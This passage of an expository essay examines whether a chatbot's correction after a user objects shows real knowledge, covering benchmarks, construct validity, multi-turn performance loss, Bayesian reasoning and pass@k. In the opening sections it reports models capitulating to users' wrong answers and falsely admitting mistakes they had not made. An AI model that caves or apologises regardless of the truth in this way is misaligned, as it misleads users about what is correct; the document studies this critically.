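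Uncertainty about the answer explains only a little of this. ChatGPT solved some of the mathematics problems correctly in all nine further attempts, yet it failed on 35.1 per cent of those in the debate. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to judge the user's wrong solutions before the debate. On problems where it had rejected the solution, it still failed 37.4 per cent of the time. In half of a sample of 30 failures, it simply apologised and accepted what the user had said.

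Wang and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the models on many examples of apologising after a mistake. A model that cannot identify the error in its answer may learn from such examples to apologise whenever a user's message looks like a correction. The researchers had no access to the training data, so this was speculation, but it fits the later finding that capitulation appears mainly after pretraining.

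These failures weaken the evidence from successful corrections, because the same readiness to agree would have looked like a model recognising its mistake if the user had argued for a right answer. But the experiment also supports the opposing side in one respect. ChatGPT had solved all of these problems before it gave way, so its final answer was a poor guide to what it could do. The simulated user always proposed an answer, so the figures do not measure how often a model gives way when a user objects without proposing one.

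### Admissions and explanations

A model's admission of a mistake is weak evidence that it made one if it makes such admissions whether or not it was wrong. Admitting and explaining a mistake may still make a correction seem more convincing. When Sharma and colleagues challenged assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 per cent of questions, so its apologies were almost no evidence that its answers had been wrong.

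*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gives a reason to doubt that an explanation is better evidence, even though explaining requires the model to identify a cause. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 wrote short answers to a question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, so a model that associated this style with adults would get it wrong.

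With no information about where the answers came from, Claude Fable 5 got 94 per cent of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent right, below the 33 per cent expected from random matching, yet reported an average confidence of 88 per cent. It assigned the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. After many of the sessions, the researcher revealed the true authors and asked the models why they had made their choices.

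DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. It used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 explanations and opened 108 by thanking the user. Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models. It may well have relied on a stereotype, but it gave that explanation only after learning the right answer, when a plausible account of the mistake was easy to construct. The study used only three texts and did not test whether a model judged better after explaining itself, so it does not show that such explanations are useless within a conversation.

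### What cues cannot explain

Those who defend corrections as evidence reply that a cue cannot convey information the user does not have or does not reveal. Pfungst's own results support them. Hans spelled words by tapping out each letter's position in a table. When Pfungst knew the positions of only "a" and "s", those were the only letters Hans got right.

Tapping also made Hans unusually easy to steer. He counted upwards, so he would always reach the right number, and a signal to stop there was enough to make him choose it. A chatbot has to write the right answer before the user can accept it. If there are *N* equally likely answers, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* − 1). With four options the chance rises from 25 to 33 per cent, but with a thousand it stays at about 0.1 per cent. With a thousand options, a single objection may explain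 why the model changed its answer, but not how it found the right one.

A model's reply depends on how far the conversation has narrowed the choice. In the author-age study, Claude Fable 5 correctly matched the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 sessions when it had three labels to choose from. When it had to estimate the writer's age without labels, it was right only 26 per cent of the time, even with a margin of three years.

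Plausible answers are also rarely equally likely. If a model says Sydney is the capital of Australia and the user objects, Canberra and Melbourne are much better guesses than most other cities. Choosing Canberra still takes some knowledge, but less than picking it from all Australian cities.

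## The case for benchmarks, and its limits

Even if the user's cues did not prompt a correction, it is a single event. Advocates of systematic testing want to know how often such corrections happen, on which questions and with which models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) contrasts two ways of justifying a claim about a model's abilities: using a benchmark, and asking the model some questions and forming an impression. Kearns considers the second neither scalable nor scientific.

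### What a benchmark adds to an anecdote

The people who run a benchmark choose the questions before they see any answers, so they can't drop the ones a model gets wrong. They also know how many attempts the model had and set the scoring rules in advance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an answer counts as right only if it matches the key. Other researchers can repeat the test or give it to a different model. A user who asks "Are you sure?" until the answer looks right has none of these safeguards.

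The number of attempts greatly affects how precisely a model's success rate can be estimated. If a model correctly answers 800 of 1,000 questions randomly sampled from a larger population, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate on that population is about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. If a user has seen one success in one attempt, the interval is 2.5 to 100 per cent.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this step from a score to performance on new questions. The test questions must be independent of the model, so developers can't have trained it on them. They must be independent draws from one population of questions, and there must be enough of them. A chat can meet the first condition better than many benchmarks do, because a question that someone makes up on the spot is unlikely to be in the training data.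 But one chat is too small a sample, and people rarely pick their questions at random.

Benchmarks express a capability as a rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so if its attempts are independent, half of its failures would be followed by a success on the next try, even if nobody had objected.

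### Which conversations people share

People who post their conversations with chatbots choose which ones to post. Suppose a model corrects itself in 10 per cent of the conversations in which it makes a mistake. If users are 20 times as likely to post a correction as an uncorrected mistake, 69 per cent of the posted conversations will show a correction. If they are 20 times as likely to post an uncorrected mistake, fewer than 1 per cent will. Even if every transcript is genuine, readers cannot work out the true rate without knowing how many conversations went unposted and why.

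Both kinds of selection are plausible, since impressive recoveries and absurd mistakes make better stories than routine exchanges. Users also select within a conversation when they decide where to stop or which part to copy.

A model's performance on the same task can vary widely between conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on about 600 instructions in simulated conversations, with ten runs for each. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Someone with all ten transcripts could often choose one to make the model look competent or another to make it look hopeless.

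Companies can also distort benchmark comparisons by reporting only some of their results. Kearns cites evidence that this happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. A fixed public test offers some protection, because outsiders can run it on any model they can access.

### Contamination and faulty scoring

Contamination occurs when a model has seen benchmark material during training. It can then score well by reproducing answers that it could not have worked out. This weakens claims about reasoning more than claims about knowledge, since a model that has memorised a capital city does have the fact stored, but reciting a memorised proof does not show that it can prove things. Contamination can also mislead users who test a chatbot with a famous riddle.

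Benchmarks can also contain scoring errors. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. If faulty tests reject every sensible solution to 10 per cent of the problems, a flawless programmer would score 90 per cent. A model that scored 95 per cent would probably have memorised what the tests accept, so its higher score would be evidence of contamination rather than greater skill.

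A score can also depend on details that should not matter. Kearns reports that paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, can shift results drastically. Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks should still give a good estimate of an ability, because the flaws of individual tests average out. But flaws average out only if they differ from test to test. If nearly all the tests present each question in a single complete message, their average score will not show how a model behaves in a longer conversation.

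### Construct validity

A test lacks construct validity if it measures the wrong thing, even if its data are clean and its scoring is accurate. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and distinguishes several parts of it. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical test of school mathematics.

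| Part | Question | How the test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a reasonable measure? | It asks for the birthdays of mathematicians |
| Content validity | Does it cover all the important aspects? | It contains only addition |
| Ecological validity | Does it resemble real use? | Pupils explain their problem bit by bit, but the test states it all at once |
| Predictive validity | Do scores predict later performance? | High scorers do no better on next year's problems |
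| Convergent and criterion validity | Do scores agree with other measures of the same ability? | Other mathematics tests rank the models differently |
| Discriminant validity | Do scores differ from measures of other abilities? | Scores mostly reflect reading skill |

To find out how well benchmarks meet these standards, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to screen out most of the remaining papers. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each one.

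Almost all the papers had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, even though a difference of a point or two between models may be due to chance. Just over half offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

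The review also shows how convenient material can distort a test. Some benchmarks take their questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger ones.

These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer assessed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review ends in 2024, so it does not show whether newer benchmarks are better.

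### Valid tests or valid interpretations

Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an argument-based account of validity, which the psychologist Michael Kane developed for educational tests. On this account, a test is not valid or invalid in itself. What can be valid is an interpretation of its scores. They summarise the idea in a formula:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the additional assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion. The measurement and assumptions must together imply the conclusion. Researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw, then the assumptions it needs. They gather evidence for and against those assumptions, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

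For example, suppose a model scores 95 per cent on school mathematics problems. Researchers can conclude that it would do about as well on similar problems in the same format if the statistical conditions about sampling and independence hold. To conclude that it would do as well when tutoring a pupil, they must also assume that spreading a problem over several messages makes no difference, so the score supports this conclusion much less strongly.

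This account applies equally to anecdotes. A genuine transcript shows that the model produced a given answer on one occasion, but concluding that the model knew the answer all along requires further assumptions, such as that it was not guessing. The dispute between people who trust conversations and people who trust benchmarks is therefore partly about which assumptions are safe.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers the argument-based account incomplete. It helps researchers justify conclusions about an ability but does little to help them say what the ability is. Freiesleben prefers an approach the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. They defined a trait by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other traits and to observable behaviour.

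In one widely used theory of human intelligence, for instance, reasoning is related to working memory, processing speed and other broad abilities, and has narrower components, such as continuing a sequence or solving a logic puzzle. A test of reasoning should therefore cover several of those components, and its scores should correlate with scores on tests of the related abilities.

Freiesleben compares this approach with a causal account, under which a test is valid only if the trait it measures exists and causes the scores. That is hard to establish for language models because researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours to identifiable parts of a model. A nomological network avoids this difficulty because it does not require reasoning to exist as a separate thing inside the model.

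The best-supported networks describe people, and abilities that occur together in humans may not do so in a language model. Freiesleben accepts this objection but argues for starting with the human network, because people will interpret words like "reasoning" in the human sense anyway.

If a model really detects its own errors, it should also be able to find similar errors in other people's work, and it should usually keep its right answers when someone questions them. A self-correction benchmark that counted only wrong answers changed to right ones would not test for either of these.

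### Task demands

Task demands can lower benchmark scores too. Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that measuring a model's probabilities generally worked as well as or better than asking it about language. They concluded that a model's failure when prompted is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether auxiliary task demands affect weaker models more. Developmental psychologists had seen this in young children, who may fail a test because they do not understand the question. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

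In one comparison, a model either had to write out its answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The problems included number patterns and trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? The answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. In another comparison, researchers tested a model by asking it to predict a word or judge a sentence, and also by measuring its probabilities directly.

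The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not for the trick questions. When the researchers followed one model through its training, the less demanding methods also revealed its abilities earlier.

Chance may explain part of the difference. A model answering at random will often pick the right answer from two options but will almost never write it unaided. Small models could therefore show a large difference without any hidden ability. This does not apply to the grammar task, where both methods used a choice between two sentences.

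All 13 models were base models without chat training, and they are now obsolete. Current models are unlikely to misunderstand such simple questions. But in ordinary conversation, a user may also reveal a problem bit by bit, and researchers have measured how this affects much newer models.

### From single questions to conversations

Laban and colleagues compared the same tasks in two formats. They took instructions from existing benchmarks for six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. They then split each instruction into small pieces.

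In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the conversational version, a second language model played the user. It first asked only how long it would be until Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then revealed at most one further piece of information per message. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

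When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The scoring did not favour single messages either. A model received credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation, so it had more attempts in the conversational version.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" separates the loss in performance from single-turn to multi-turn tasks into two parts. Aptitude, a model's score in its better runs, fell by about 15 per cent. Unreliability, the gap between its better and worse runs, rose by 112 per cent. The models could still do most of the tasks in conversation, but much less consistently. They tended to answer before they had enough information, fill in the missing details with assumptions, and rely too heavily on their earlier wrong answers.

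In a further experiment, the researchers added a final message that repeated everything the user had already said, as a user might do to rescue a failed conversation. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent when it received the original instruction in one message. The repetition added no facts, so many of the failures could not have come from a lack of information or ability. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt.

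#### Results for newer models

Later models still do worse in conversation. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming tasks.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks from the same collection. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent with one message and 55.4 per cent with several. The table shows the results for two of the newer models.

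| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Databases | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Software tools | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The database figures should be read with caution because five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 per cent in conversation, which suggests that something in the set-up limited them all. Chen and colleagues raised one of the five, Gemma 4, from 42 to 64 per cent with further training. This shows that at least some of the tasks it had failed were possible in this format, though part of the gain may have come from learning the conventions of the test.

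The demands that Hu and Frank studied affected strong models less than weak ones, but that is not clearly true of this one. In mathematics, the odds of a right answer fell by a factor of about 6 for the small model Llama 3.1-8B and about 10 for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither model's score in conversation was a good guide to what it could do with a complete question.

Chen and colleagues also found that messages could lower accuracy even when they left the task unchanged. Two neutral questions about a detail of the task lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points on average. If the user instead proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy fell by 8.1 points. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna calculated someone's pay using a rate of $0.90 per task that the user had suggested and then withdrawn.

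*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that all five models tested scored lower in conversation than when given complete instructions in a single message, by 13.7 to 22.4 points out of 100. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points in conversation. The single-message ranking therefore did not predict which model's score would fall least.

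One experiment replaced a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. A model's own earlier text can evidently help or hurt its performance. Some of these changes may have come just from regenerating the answer, although a smaller experiment with one model found an effect beyond that.

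Studies of other uses found similar results. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' medical questions and found that GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for later ones. This comparison is less controlled because the later questions may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found that good retrieval for single questions did not predict robust performance over several messages.

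Not every model does worse in conversation. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, some models did better over several messages and others did better with one. Conversation caused models to forget earlier instructions, but it also divided the work into simpler steps. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered between 75 and 100 per cent of the performance lost in conversation. None of the models in these studies was among the strongest available by the end of 2026, so the gap may be smaller for those.

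The simulated users in these experiments supplied information or asked about it, but did not tell the model that its answer was wrong. The experiments therefore did not measure how often a model corrects itself after an objection, though they do show that researchers cannot infer that rate from a benchmark of single questions.

### What each kind of evidence is suited to

One conversation can be enough to show that a model can do something, such as produce a correct proof of an open problem. If the user shared the conversation because it was impressive, that weakens the evidence only if many people tried and a model could have guessed the answer. As Gwern's maxim implies, a failure in a chat or on a benchmark is much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something.

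To find out how often a model succeeds, researchers need many attempts and a record of all of them. That rate applies most directly to the kinds of question and the format they tested. A mathematics benchmark can estimate how often a chatbot solves a complete problem on its first try. To estimate how often the chatbot corrects a mistake after a user objects, researchers have to include both in the test.

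## How much one correction should change our estimate

Under given assumptions, a reader of a transcript can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a single correction should change their estimate of whether the model knew the answer. A benchmark score doesn't show whether the model knew it in that particular conversation.

The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A 75 per cent chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1. On the forum LessWrong, DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby give the rule in this form:

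posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. A correction therefore supports the claim that a model knew the answer only if a model that did not know it would have been less likely to make the correction.

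### A model that knows and a model that guesses

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question and gives it 90 per cent of the time, or knows nothing and guesses at random. Suppose also that the two start out equally likely. These numbers and the results that follow from them are illustrative.

The statistician Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, used a similar model to correct exam scores for guessing. In his simplest version, people who know an answer always give it, so a wrong answer proves ignorance and no later correction could change that. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a method for estimating what students have mastered, is more forgiving. As *StanBKT* (2026) explains, it allows for a "slip", a wrong answer from someone who knows, as well as a lucky guess. *Frac-BKT Under Mechanism Scrutiny* (2026) gives the formula for updating the estimate after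 each answer. For a wrong answer it is equivalent to:

P(knows | wrong) = *Ms* / (*Ms* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *g*))

Here *M* is the earlier probability that the student knows, *s* is the probability of a slip and *g* is the probability of a lucky guess.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can answer a question with four options, and that otherwise it guesses. A capable model gets the question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a guessing model gets it wrong 75 per cent of the time. A wrong first answer lowers the chance that the model is capable to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.75), or 12 per cent, before the user has replied.

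The user now says "That is wrong", and the second answer is right. A model that knows the answer would give it at this point 90 per cent of the time. A guesser has three options left and would pick the right one a third of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 1/3, or 2.7, which raises the chance that the model knows the answer from 12 to 26 per cent. The correction is evidence of knowledge, but it does not make up for the mistake. If the first answer had been right, the estimate would have risen to 78 per cent.

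People who cite a correction as proof of knowledge usually ignore the first answer. That error matters less if models often make mistakes on things they know. If a model that knows the answer gives it on only 60 per cent of tries, the estimated probability that the model knows it falls to 35 per cent after the error and returns to 49 per cent after the correction.

The starting estimate matters too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that frontier models had encoded at least 95 per cent of the facts it tested, so for a well-known fact a reader might reasonably start at 96 per cent. With the original 10 per cent rate of slips, the estimate drops to 76 per cent after the error and rises to 90 per cent after the correction. The reader can conclude that the model probably knew the answer, but mostly because the starting estimate was high.

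### The number of possible answers

The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how easily a guesser could find the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, "That is wrong" reveals the answer, so both kinds of model switch to it and the ratio is 1. With 1,000 equally likely answers, a guesser has a 1 in 999 chance of being right on the second try, and the ratio is about 900. The table assumes the user says only "That is wrong", except in the last row.

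| Question | Chance that the model knows, after the error | Likelihood ratio of the correction | Chance that the model knows, after the correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| 4 options | 12% | 2.7 | 26% |
| 20 options | 10% | 17 | 64% |
| 1,000 possible answers | 9% | about 900 | 99% |
| 1,000 possible answers, and the user supplies the right one | 9% | 1 | 9% |

Under these assumptions, an error followed by a correction lowers the estimate overall when there are 11 or fewer options and raises it when there are 12 or more. A different rate of slips would change this threshold.

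Tests on real models show how easy it is to correct an answer when there are few options. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told models whether an answer was wrong, but not where the error was. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, LLaMA-8B at first scored 21 per cent, slightly worse than random guessing. One correction method raised its score to 61 per cent, fixing about half its mistakes. On problems from the AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the same method raised its score from 9 to 20 per cent, fixing about an eighth of its mistakes. The AIME problems may also have been harder, but each AIME correction is much stronger evidence of ability because a guesser would almost never produce one.

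Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, found a similar pattern when they told small models that an answer was wrong and asked for another. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy rose by 10.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about sport, but by only 0.2 points on school mathematics problems with numerical answers. The researchers attribute part of such gains to the model having fewer answers left to choose from once it learns that its answer was wrong.

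How much one correction should change our estimate depends on how many plausible answers there were. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) grouped four-option questions about the same passage into fives and pooled each group's 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question to its answer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 70 to 47 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 96 to 92 per cent. The weaker model had apparently relied more on eliminating poor options. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with the right answers to questions about other passages. The lists were as long as before, but every text model now did at least as well as it had on the original four-option questions.

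Even an open question can therefore have few plausible answers. If a model with only a vague idea of Australia's capital would pick Canberra 40 per cent of the time after the user rejects Sydney, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4, or about 2.3, which is closer to the four-option case than to the 1,000-answer one.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports how often models gave the right answer when they changed a wrong one on open trivia questions. The rate was about 27 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 34 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. Blind guessing among thousands of names could not produce such rates, but we cannot tell from these rates how many corrections came from firm knowledge and how many from a good guess among a few candidates.

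### What the user said

The likelihood ratio compares how two kinds of model would respond to the same message, so it depends on the message. If the user supplies the right answer and both kinds of model repeat it equally often, the ratio is 1, even on a question with 1,000 possible answers. The estimate then stays at 9 per cent, however confident the model's new explanation sounds. Experiments are needed to show how closely real models fit this assumption.

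A hint falls in between. If it reduces 1,000 possible answers to ten, a guesser would succeed 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 9, and the estimate would rise from 9 to 47 per cent. Without the hint, the same correction would have raised it to 99 per cent.

A model's correction can be more informative when the user's prompt reveals less about the answer. On a yes-or-no question, "That is wrong" leaves only one possible answer, but a model can respond to "Are you sure?" by keeping its answer. If a model that knows the answer would switch to it 90 per cent of the time and a guesser would do so half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.8, and the estimated probability that the model knows the answer rises from 17 to 26 per cent. This holds only if the model does not treat the question as a polite way of saying that it is wrong.

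These calculations also assume that someone can tell which answer is right. A user who cannot tell sees only that the answer changed. To interpret the change, that user would also need to know how often the model replaces right answers when challenged in the same way.

### Repeated tries

If a model is right with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability that it is right at least once in *k* tries is:

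1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that is right 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k.

Reporting only that the model eventually answered correctly discards most of the evidence. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to succeed on a single try as one that is right 10 per cent of the time. It is only about 1.5 times as likely to succeed at least once in ten tries, because it is almost certain to do so and the weaker model usually does too. If the two models start out equally likely, a success on a single try raises the probability that it was the better model to 90 per cent, but at least one success in ten tries raises it only to 61 per cent.

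*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) views repeated tries more favourably. It treats the gap between a model's success rate on one try and on many as a sign that the model can produce solutions but does not do so consistently. This supports the idea of latent capability, at least for tasks such as writing a long program, where a lucky success is very unlikely.

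Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show how pass@k can mislead when there are few possible answers. In one example, a model without specialised training "solved" every problem in a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, given 8,192 tries at each. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using between 2 and 32 tries to limit this effect. But a model that guesses at random among 30 equally likely answers will still find the right one within 32 tries about two thirds of the time.

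Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training examples, the model without specialised training solved 14.9 per cent at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1 per cent at least four fifths of the time. Most of its successes were on problems it could not solve reliably.

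They also describe two hypothetical models that both score 50 per cent on a single try. One has an even chance of solving any problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. If each model's tries were independent and users asked it to try again after a mistake, the first would correct half its mistakes and the second would correct none. The first model would look better at correcting itself, but only because its answers were less consistent.

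Tries within one conversation are not independent, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A guesser that avoids every rejected answer will do better than the formula predicts, and a model that keeps returning to an earlier mistake may do worse.

Repeating a question is more useful when someone counts every result. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a 1 in 10 million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times in a row. However, a model that happened to settle on the right option without good reason could also answer correctly all ten times by repeating that choice.

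### Partial knowledge

The main thing missing from the two-state picture is partial knowledge. A model may be able to rule out some answers, or rank the right one second, without knowing which is right.

Education researchers faced the same problem with answer-until-correct tests, in which students get feedback after each choice and keep choosing until they are right. Wilcox, in *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test*, assumes that students rule out as many wrong options as they can and then guess among the rest. Under that assumption, researchers can use the second and later choices to help estimate how many students had partial knowledge.

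Adding a state of partial knowledge changes the four-option example considerably. Suppose a model can rule out two of the wrong options but cannot choose between the other two. Its first answer is wrong half the time, and after an objection to a wrong answer, its second is always right. If full knowledge, partial knowledge and pure guessing start out equally likely, their probabilities after an error and a correction are about 11, 60 and 30 per cent respectively, so partial knowledge is the best explanation.

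Experiments on perception have found signs of partial information in people's second choices. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people had to say which of three intervals contained a faint touch. When their first choice was wrong, their second was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Similar experiments on vision have given mixed results, according to *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007).

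In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) found the same kind of evidence in language models. He told models that their earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked them to choose again. On questions they had actually got wrong, nearly all the models whose answer probabilities he could examine chose the right answer more often than chance. When they changed their answer, most of them usually switched to the option that had been their second choice in the original test. Their corrections therefore reflected more than luck, although the models had originally given another answer a higher probability.

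Some models do no better than guessing when told that their answer is wrong. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models when their answers to four-option mathematics questions were wrong. Guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33.3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer 41.3 per cent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2 per cent and GPT-4o 33.4 per cent. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 each found it about 17 per cent of the time.

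The two-state picture fits Mistral Large badly. The model got 75 per cent of the questions right at first. With a 10 per cent rate of slips, that would imply it knew 77 per cent of the answers and should have corrected about half its mistakes. It corrected a third as many. This may be because it often repeated the answer it had just learned was wrong, or because it held a misconception that made a second wrong option more attractive than the right one. Wilcox allows for misconceptions in students too, after finding that two of 30 test items did not fit a model based on partial knowledge and guessing alone. A student with a misconception may rule out the right answer from the start and need more tries to find it than someone who guesses at random.

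## Whether the follow-up message supplies the answer

Researchers have studied how much corrections depend on what the user reveals. They counted how many mistakes models corrected after different follow-up messages, which ranged from a neutral request to check an answer to a plain statement of the right one.

### A neutral request to check

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (five-option questions about everyday matters) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and described any problems, then answered again with the review in its input. It could review and answer again at most twice.

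In one version of the test, the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and asked the model to review it only if it was wrong, as some earlier studies had done. In the other, the model had to review every answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After reviewing only wrong answers | After reviewing every answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
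| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains disappeared when nobody told the models which answers were wrong.

GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer pushes the model towards another option. Some of the other declines may be due to chance. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the CommonSenseQA questions, for example, so its two-point fall amounts to four questions. But the researchers also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and all three lowered both models' scores.

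A follow-up can also help by explaining the task better than the first prompt did. Self-Refine, a well-known correction method, had seemed to make a model better at writing text that contains a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues reran this test with the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1, but the follow-up contained more informative instructions than the first prompt. When the first prompt had better instructions, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and the follow-up lowered this to 75.1. Users who object to an answer often explain what they meant, and the model may then succeed because the question is clearer.

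In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found similar flaws in other studies. Reflexion, another correction method, produced its feedback on HotpotQA by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. In studies of harmful answers, researchers asked models to remove harmful content in a second draft but hadn't asked them to avoid it in the first. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that, up to mid-2024, no major study had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks under fair conditions with only their own feedback. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, for instance, the model can check each name separately.

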